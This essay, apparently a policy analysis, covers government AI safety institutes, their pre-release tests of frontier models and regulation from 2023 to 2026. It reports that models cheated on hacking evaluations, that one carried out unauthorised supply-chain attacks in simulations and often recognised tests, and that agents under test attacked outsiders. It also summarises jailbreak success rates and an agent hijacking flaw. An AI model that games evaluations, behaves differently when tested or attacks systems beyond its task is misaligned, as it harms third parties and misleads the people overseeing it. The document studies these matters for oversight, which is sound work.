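Britain's AI Security Institute published its first broad set of results in December 2025. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described the results as "putting hard numbers behind a discussion often driven by speculation".

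The argument can fail even if each of its five steps is likely to succeed. If each had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. Testing can be worthwhile even if it stops at the third step, because a company that hears privately about a flaw can fix it. But conditional rules were supposed to lead to regulation, which depends on the last two steps.

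### From Bletchley to the 2024 agreements

Britain set up the first AI safety institute (UK AISI) in November 2023, the month it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments an "empirical understanding" of how safe frontier systems are. By February 2024, the institute had begun testing models before their release. It published its first results three months later, from tests of models that were already public, according to its *Fourth progress report*. By November 2024, ten such bodies had joined an international network, according to UK AISI.

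The International AI Safety Report also grew out of the summit. TechRepublic's *U.K.'s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* explains that the governments at Bletchley wanted a shared understanding of the risks to inform their decisions, and that 96 experts summarised the existing research for the 2025 edition. Such a report can spread a government's test results much more widely, but only if the government publishes them. The 2026 edition drew on evidence published before December 2025, and the British institute released its first broad set of results just after that cut-off.

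The American institute opened in February 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. That August it signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says that these gave it access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on how to test them. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies and to work with its British counterpart, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). The agreements were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, and they gave the government no power over a model's release.

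### The first joint test, from access to publication

The two institutes first tested a model together in autumn 2024, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released on 22 October. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that they had a "limited period" of access to a pre-release version, but did not give the number of days.

Staff first ran the model on a small set of practice tasks and checked the results for problems in their own set-up that might be limiting its performance. They corrected the prompts and the test software, then ran the full set. In many tasks the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it the task and a record of what it had done so far, the model proposed a command, and the software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and returned the result. The model could use a command line, Python and a file editor.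 For hacking tasks it also had Ghidra, a program that helps people work out what compiled software does.

The institutes mostly took their human comparisons from existing results. Biologists with PhD-level expertise had already answered the LAB-Bench questions. The 40 hacking challenges in the American test came from public competitions, where the fastest human team had needed from two minutes to almost 25 hours, depending on the challenge. The British institute had experts rate its 47 hacking tasks by the skill they required. The levels included "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer who knows little about security, and "apprentice", someone with one to three years' experience in the field.

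| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US, 40 tasks) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Non-expert hacking tasks (UK, 29 tasks) | 90% | 82% |
| Apprentice hacking tasks (UK, 14 tasks) | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning programs (US, best human result = 100%) | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% |

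The hacking figures count a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Some of the differences come down to a single task. The scores of 36% and 29% on the apprentice tasks represent five tasks and four, and in the American test the upgraded model solved 13 challenges while its best rival solved 14. The gap between the model and human experts is clearer, since the model solved no American challenge that had taken the fastest human team longer than 75 minutes.

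The British testers also gave the model hints on tasks it had failed, to find out how much help it would need from a person. In one task with three security flaws, it regularly found two but could not exploit the third even with extra hints. Testing with hints is useful because a real attacker would probably work alongside the model.

In biology, the American institute used five of LAB-Bench's eight sets of questions. The model did much worse than the experts on three sets and about as well on questions about tables. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the experts when it could use Python and specialist biology software, and much worse without them. Testing the model only without these tools would have produced a reassuring result. The British institute ran its own biology tests but did not publish the findings.

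The most worrying results were about safeguards. The British institute reused, unchanged, a jailbreak it had developed against the previous version of the model. The new model complied with 78% of harmful requests from a public test set on the first attempt, and with 98% within five attempts. When the model worked as an agent, a simple attack raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%. Both institutes wrote that these results were consistent with earlier research on other companies' models. They tested only the model's built-in refusals, so their results do not show whether Anthropic's other protections, such as monitoring, would have stopped an attacker.

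They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published the report four weeks after it, on 19 November. The report does not mention any right for Anthropic to comment on the text or ask for changes. It warns against treating the results as an indication of whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release".

The first four steps of the argument worked, at least in part. The institutes got access, ran careful tests, found weak safeguards and told the public. The fifth step did not work, partly because no rule stated how well a model's safeguards had to resist attack, so the institutes had no standard by which a 78% jailbreak success rate was a failure. Holding back one model also would not have reduced the danger much if its competitors were just as easy to jailbreak.

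### What outside testers can add

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the second joint test, in December 2024. o1 solved 45% of the American hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model, and the challenges it solved included three on cryptography that no other model had solved. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the US government's cybersecurity agency read records of its attempts. Government testers can call on such specialists, who know how real attackers work, more easily than most outside groups can.

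The results also needed careful reading. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools, so the testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors. The institutes warned that a better-optimised version might score higher. NIST's summary gave o1 36% on the British apprentice tasks and the best other model 46%. The full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave both models 46%, so an official who read only the summary would have thought that o1 was behind.

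A government institute can give rival companies' models the same test before release, which is hard for any one developer to do. In 2026, Britain's institute found that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Claude Mythos Preview, to complete one of its long simulated attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute concluded the recent gains in hacking ability were not confined to one company's models.

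An outside test can also give a less reassuring picture of a model than the company's own tests. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model had never attacked the surrounding computer systems in its tests. On 28 September, the British institute reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (which reach victims through software they rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, because the tests were different and Astra often recognises a simulation.

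### The British institute's published trends

For its first two years, the British institute shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined the results and found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. That 50% average is not directly comparable with the 36% from the first joint test, which counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded.

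The institute published much more in 2026, and UK AISI's *Blog* summarises the main findings:

- **Autonomy in hacking:** The length of the tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and the pace had increased.
- **Safeguards:** In February the institute announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems.
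- **Biology:** Removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models worked as a safeguard, but people might be able to undo it by training the model further.
- **Open models:** The best models that anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

The last finding gives governments a rough estimate of how long restrictions on closed models can help. If a company limits access to a new hacking ability, people who want to misuse it may be able to download a model with a similar ability about half a year later. Software makers would have that long to fix the flaws such a model could find.

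The trends depend partly on how the institute tests. It found that letting agents use more computing power changed both their measured ability and how fast the frontier appeared to advance. It also found cheating in all its hacking evaluations. A legislature that wrote a particular score into law would therefore also have to specify how much computing power agents may use and how testers should count successes achieved by cheating.

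### Access that companies can withdraw

An institute that relies on voluntary access can lose it. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that in September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the British institute, the first time it had released a model that way. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give the institute its new models to test. The US government had asked developers to keep unreleased models from Britain and reportedly dropped the request in October.

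The institute can still test a model once it is on sale, and it later published results for Mythos 5.1. A withdrawal therefore does less damage to the public record, but these tests come too late to influence the release. One advantage of voluntary cooperation is that a company may give a helpful partner deeper access than it would give a regulator. When the British institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in 2025, the two sides met roughly weekly, and OpenAI set up special configurations so that testers could look for weak points.

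Institutes also cannot block a release. The British institute is not a regulator, and it intends its tests as early warnings of potential harm, according to a summary of its approach by the trade association techUK (2024). It called itself a "supplementary layer of oversight". Its warnings have an effect only if the developer or another part of government acts on them.

### Short tests

Developers often give outside testers very little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing periods that companies and testers have disclosed. An AI model compiled the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong, but many quote the companies' own documents.

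| Model | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 8 days | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 working days | One week |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most such evaluations, nearly seven times as long as the British institute had for Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Declining is better than giving false reassurance, but it leaves the public without a finding.

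In both of their 2024 reports, the institutes wrote that users would probably find ways to get the models to do more than the institutes had. They planned longer tests after release and expected their methods to improve with each exercise. But tests after release cannot help with dangers that arise while a company is using a model only internally.

Rushed or careless testing can itself do harm. In July 2026, agents that the British institute was testing attacked outsiders.

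### Secret methods and secret results

The British institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot train their models to pass its tests. It publishes selected results but withholds commercial secrets and anything that could endanger national security.

Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend. In the first joint test, 32 of the British institute's 47 hacking tasks were private, and the models did slightly worse on them than on the public ones, possibly because some public tasks were in the models' training data. There were too few tasks to be sure. Publishing the private tasks would gradually make them less useful too.

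Secrecy about the results is harder to reconcile with the argument that testing produces public evidence. A withheld finding may still influence ministers, but people outside government cannot check it or use it to argue for a law. In June 2026, officials told the American institute to pause its public reports while the government set up a new, partly classified testing system, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

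Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks", as quoted in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also called for verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions. Governments could answer much of this objection without helping attackers by publishing which dangers they tested for, how long they had to test and whether a model crossed a threshold, while keeping the tasks and the dangerous answers secret.

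### When a test looks like approval

A company can gain credibility from a government test whatever the result. The institutes tried to prevent this with their warning about the 2024 results, and the British institute has said that it doesn't label systems safe or unsafe.

OpenAI wrote in its safety report on o1 that the American and British institutes had tested a version of the model, but that the tests were "not included in this report". When o1 came out on 5 December 2024, readers of the report knew that two governments had examined the model but not what they had found. The institutes published their results 13 days later. People who hear about a government test but don't read the disclaimer may assume that the model did well. Releasing even a short government summary on the same day as the model would make that mistake much harder to make.

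### Whether a result has changed a release or a law

No government test is publicly known to have delayed or stopped the release of a frontier model. The closest case is a repair to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that carries out tasks on a computer, after the American institute found flaws in it in 2025. An attacker could get past its protections, take remote control of a session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its own account, reposted in brainai-pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The institute found the problem by combining ordinary software flaws with weaknesses in the AI model, so a test of the model alone would probably have missed it.

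The important delays of 2026 had other origins:

- **Astra, August:** OpenAI slowed the release because of its own evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
- **GPT-6.1 Astra, September:** OpenAI chose not to release the model because of its own safety concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported. The story appeared on the day the British institute published its finding about the earlier Astra, but the timing alone is not evidence of a connection.
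- **Anthropic's next model, November:** Dario Amodei said that the six-week delay, also the company's own choice, could last longer if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

Government tests may have had more influence than these cases suggest. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the institute's tests strengthen safeguards and inform release decisions. If a company improved a filter after a private warning, outsiders might never learn of it. This secrecy makes both the institutes' successes and their failures hard to count.

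Test results have reached people who make or influence laws. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, used the first joint test in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* to argue that safety standards were alarmingly weak. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) praised the American institute for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for its research on their security flaws. But the office cited this work as evidence of the institute's value to American leadership in AI, not as a reason for stricter safeguards on American models.

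The nearest thing to a legal effect is the executive order of June 2026, under which the government asks developers for early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The order does not require developers to submit a model, wait for permission, or stop if tests go badly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine connects the order with the arrival of models such as Mythos and with real AI-assisted attacks, but does not mention a government test among the causes. The order suggests that officials respond to evidence of danger when the danger is easy to demonstrate, in this case by asking for more testing.

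## Governments and the evaluation program since 2025

The 2023 argument assumed that evidence of danger would persuade governments to impose conditional rules on every developer. In 2025 the US federal government moved away from such rules, even as test results became more worrying. The European Union and several American states adopted rules anyway, and in the spring of 2026 the federal government resumed testing, mainly for hacking ability.

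### The turn of 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the closest the United States had come to a mandatory federal rule for frontier models. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government and share the results of safety tests. The order only required reporting, so a developer with alarming results could carry on. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and told officials to write an AI Action Plan, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

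The next month's summit in Paris was the deadline for the safety frameworks that 16 companies had promised in Seoul, but by then the organisers had made investment and adoption its main subjects. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing declaration. The American institute did not take part, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

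Both countries then renamed their institutes. In February 2025, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, dropped bias and free speech from its scope, and added a team on criminal misuse. The institute kept its work on weapons, hacking and loss of control.

The American change went further. A draft announcement in May 2025 kept the word "safety" and most of the institute's responsibilities. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without that word, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He still wanted a place where people could ask whether a model was safe, but added, "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The center also became responsible for guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

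In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the announcement as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The testing did largely continue that mission. But supporters of conditional rules had expected government tests to lead to regulation, and the center's minister had now ruled that out.

In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the administration needed help from the courts or Congress. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a single national standard.

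Evidence of danger had grown throughout this period, especially in biology, but it did not visibly slow the federal government's move away from regulation.

### What became law anyway

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives them a detailed way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so it deals with misalignment as well as misuse.

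In the United States, the states acted first. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Trump's order evidently did not deter the Illinois legislature. The House passed the bill unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

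Dunne (2026) thinks the three states coordinated, because their laws share definitions and core duties and each adds something. The table compares the laws and the European code with the parts of an if-then commitment.

| Part of the commitment | EU Code of Practice | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Company sets them in measurable terms | Company explains how it sets them | Company explains how it sets them |
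| Evaluations | Required, usually with outside evaluators | Company publishes its methods and a summary of results | Company publishes its methods and a summary of results |
| Safeguards | Enough to make the risk acceptable by the company's criteria | Whatever the company's framework promises | Whatever the company's framework promises |
| Halt if safeguards fall short | Yes, by the company's criteria | Only if the company's framework promises one | Only if the company's framework promises one |
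| Outside check | European Commission | No regular audit | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | 72 hours |

Under the state laws, a company can break the law by ignoring its own voluntary policy. Suppose a developer has a model that lacks good safeguards and can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If the developer's published framework promises to withhold such a model and the developer releases it anyway, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promises only a report on the risk, the developer can publish the report and release the model.

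The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder to break a promise quietly but no harder to withdraw one. It may even discourage strong promises, because a company that promises little has less to violate. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small. California's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

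Enforcement was another weakness. While the Illinois bill awaited signature, the law firm Akerman noted that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that a developer was following its own framework. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York's legislature had originally required audits, but the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

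Illinois has filled this gap with a law that takes effect in January 2027, but developers have until January 2028 to meet its framework and audit requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors must have expertise in frontier safety and no financial conflict of interest. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that they will examine the company's internal controls and that the public will get a summary and a redacted report.

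An audit of this kind can show that a company did what it promised, but not that the promise was enough, because the auditor uses the company's own framework as the standard. Campos's 2023 objection therefore applies to the laws as well as the policies they copied, since no state has set a limit on acceptable risk.

### Does any law require a pause?

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that no government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. The best counterexample is Measure 4.2 of the European code, which allows a signatory to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the model's systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce the risks, for example by adding safeguards or restricting, withholding or withdrawing the model, and reassess them.

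As written, this is a complete conditional scaling limit, with each company setting its own criteria for acceptable risk. It applies to development as well as release, and the code also provides for a safety margin to allow for errors in the tests. Two signatories could build identical models that help trained biologists but not beginners, and only one would have to stop, because its criteria treat help for experts as unacceptable without further safeguards while the other's mention only beginners.

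The code is also voluntary, but developers that don't sign still have to meet the AI Act's general duties. The Commission can ask a company to restrict or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than California's, but the Act does not set a level of model ability at which the Commission must use them.

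Karnofsky was therefore right about specific safeguards but overstated the case on pauses. The EU has written down a duty to stop but largely lets the companies decide when it applies.

American legislators have also tried to write a duty to stop into law. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The first version of New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban, but the rewritten version, which is close to the law California later enacted, does not. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that among state bills up to June 2026, the strictest failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

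This supports both METR's hope in 2023 that voluntary policies would serve as practice for regulation and the worry that companies would set the upper limit on what regulation requires. The states have copied the parts that companies were already carrying out, such as publishing a framework and reporting results, and left out the part that would be expensive.

### Washington returns to testing

The American center never entirely stopped testing. After it was renamed, it published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek and asked for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies that give it models before release. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were still in force, but the center had renegotiated them to fit the Commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps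 up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

The center changed directors shortly before the new agreements. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly had to leave the job after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him.

*Trump Eyes Federal Reviews for Advanced AI Models Before Launch* (Ticong, 2026) recounted a New York Times report that the administration was already considering a larger step and might review advanced models before their launch, with a focus on cybersecurity and national security. Trump had a draft order ready in late May but pulled it back, on 21 May according to the opinion site American Courant. He signed the order on 2 June.

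The order gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, the leading role. Within 60 days, the NSA and other agencies had to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide what score would make a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision about each model. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", which they and the government choose together.

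The order explicitly rules out any mandatory licence or approval before release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* noted that developers still decided when to release their models, and that the earlier agreements with the Commerce Department had not included classified tests by national security agencies.

Like an if-then commitment, the order has a condition, but very little follows from meeting it. Crossing the threshold leads to a request for access, and no required safeguard or delay depends on the evaluation results. The condition is also secret. Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. Under the 2023 proposals, companies would know the threshold early so that they could prepare safeguards before reaching it.

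The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It suggested having federally funded research centres do the assessment, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Using the centres would add some time and expense, but would bring in outside experts without publishing anything that could help an attacker.

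On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration later declined to produce key documents anyway (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

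### What the American center still publishes

The civilian center still publishes some work, although officials told it in June to stop reporting on the abilities of leading models. It assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released on 16 June, and NIST lists that assessment on the center's page. It has also issued advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and invited comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. ABC News' November report that the center had stopped publishing its research was not quite right.

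In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the center. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. The models usually answered questions even after recognising that the information could be misused, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

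The public can therefore still learn about the center's methods, some Chinese models and some research by its partners. But it no longer gets reports like the one the American and British institutes published together in 2024, which gave results for a named American model soon after its release. Those results were the most likely to support an argument for regulating American companies. When NIST announced the May agreements, it gave a total of more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models not yet released, but outsiders can't learn from that total what the tests found.

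### Control without published rules

The government soon went beyond what the order described. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Within days, the government imposed what the Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called a "chaotic federal ban" on its use by foreigners. Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with the government approving each customer's access (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

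OpenAI agreed but objected to making this "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) by the risk-analysis firm RANE. RANE warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models, but a White House official denied that the administration gave approvals, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

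*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the result a de facto licensing regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reached the same conclusion and called the framework "voluntary" in name only.

These interventions show that an American government can restrict a frontier model within days if it wants to. In 2023 many people doubted that the political will for this would ever exist. But the restrictions limited who could use a finished model and did not stop OpenAI or Anthropic from training the next one. The reported reason was security fears, not a test result that outsiders could examine or a threshold the companies had crossed.

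Axios' *AI+ Government* described the approach as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case decisions without clear rules. A known rule would have served both sides of the 2023 compromise better. Without one, people who think the danger is small have reason to fear arbitrary restrictions, and people who think it is large can't count on officials to intervene next time.

In September the administration added a set of promises signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It relies on independent audits and internal controls and leaves the companies to regulate themselves, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump then formed a "Super Intelligence Force" to work with the companies.

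On 3 December, the force and the companies set the first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. If they meet the December deadline, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires audits. However, the accord is nonbinding, and the hiring deadline does not determine what the auditors may see or what happens after a bad report.

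### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to replace these arrangements with law. Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a six-point framework in October. NIST would set standards covering catastrophic risks, including loss of control and agents that escape from test environments. Government and outside testers would examine models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. The framework has no legislative text, and Cantwell's staff had not decided on penalties, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

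Earlier in the year, Cantwell had co-sponsored a Republican senator's bill to give NIST's center a basis in law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. Within a year, ambitions had grown from voluntary to compulsory testing.

By 4 December there were three more detailed proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

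| Proposal | Who tests | Main requirement | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards before internal or external use | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release | Introduced by a Democratic senator |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Outside verification, without binding federal safety standards | Democratic sponsor; the Republican who co-led the first version has not formally joined |

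The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the 2023 proposals, and in some ways goes further. It covers models that a company uses only internally, which most early policies handled badly. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

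Its greatest weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress had passed such a law on the day Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, those measures would have taken effect about two weeks after the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. Over those 18 months, the best models became far better at hacking.

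None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, although the White House asked for a single national standard in March. Republican leaders have not accepted leaving those laws in place. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, wants a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune is working on a separate bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, Democrats will control Congress from January, which improves the bills' chances, but the president prefers voluntary standards and could still veto them.

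### Why Washington changed course

Supporters of the evaluation program could see the events of 2026 as a late success, in which tests revealed a danger and the government acted. The timing is consistent with this view. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Britain's institute soon confirmed the model's unusual hacking ability. The new testing agreements followed four weeks after the announcement, and Trump signed his order four weeks after that. WilmerHale also linked the order to growing concern about how the newest models could help attackers.

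But the change seems to have been a response to one model, Mythos, whose hacking ability was easy to demonstrate, rather than to test results in general. The 2025 warnings about biology produced no comparable response, and the order's classified tests cover only hacking. If officials had been responding to the whole body of evidence, they would probably have included biological weapons and misalignment too. Tests revealed Mythos's ability, however, so the model and the evaluation evidence are not entirely separate explanations.

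National security concerns explain the form of the response better than its timing. They explain the NSA's leading role, the secret threshold, the restrictions on foreign users and the request that developers keep unreleased models from Britain's institute. A government that mainly wanted evidence to inform the public would be unlikely to have told its own testers to stop publishing. But officials had worried about competition with China throughout 2025, when that worry was an argument for fewer rules. Mythos gave them a reason to see an American model as a security problem as well as an advantage.

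The summer's break-ins came too late to cause the order. They may not have caused the August framework either, although Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, noted that it arrived weeks after AI agents had breached companies. The order's 60-day deadline fell on 1 August and the White House finished two days later, so the deadline is enough to explain the timing. Later proposals match the incidents more closely, since Cantwell's concern with agents that escape and the SAFE AI Act's liability for unintended attacks both address what happened that summer.

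Electoral politics probably helped the bills more than the order. Cantwell published her framework a month before the midterm elections, and the stronger bills appeared after them, when Democrats could expect to control the committees. The unanimous vote in the Illinois House suggests legislators saw little political danger in supporting AI safety rules. But Trump began to change course six months before the elections, and apart from the timing there is little evidence that he did so to win votes.
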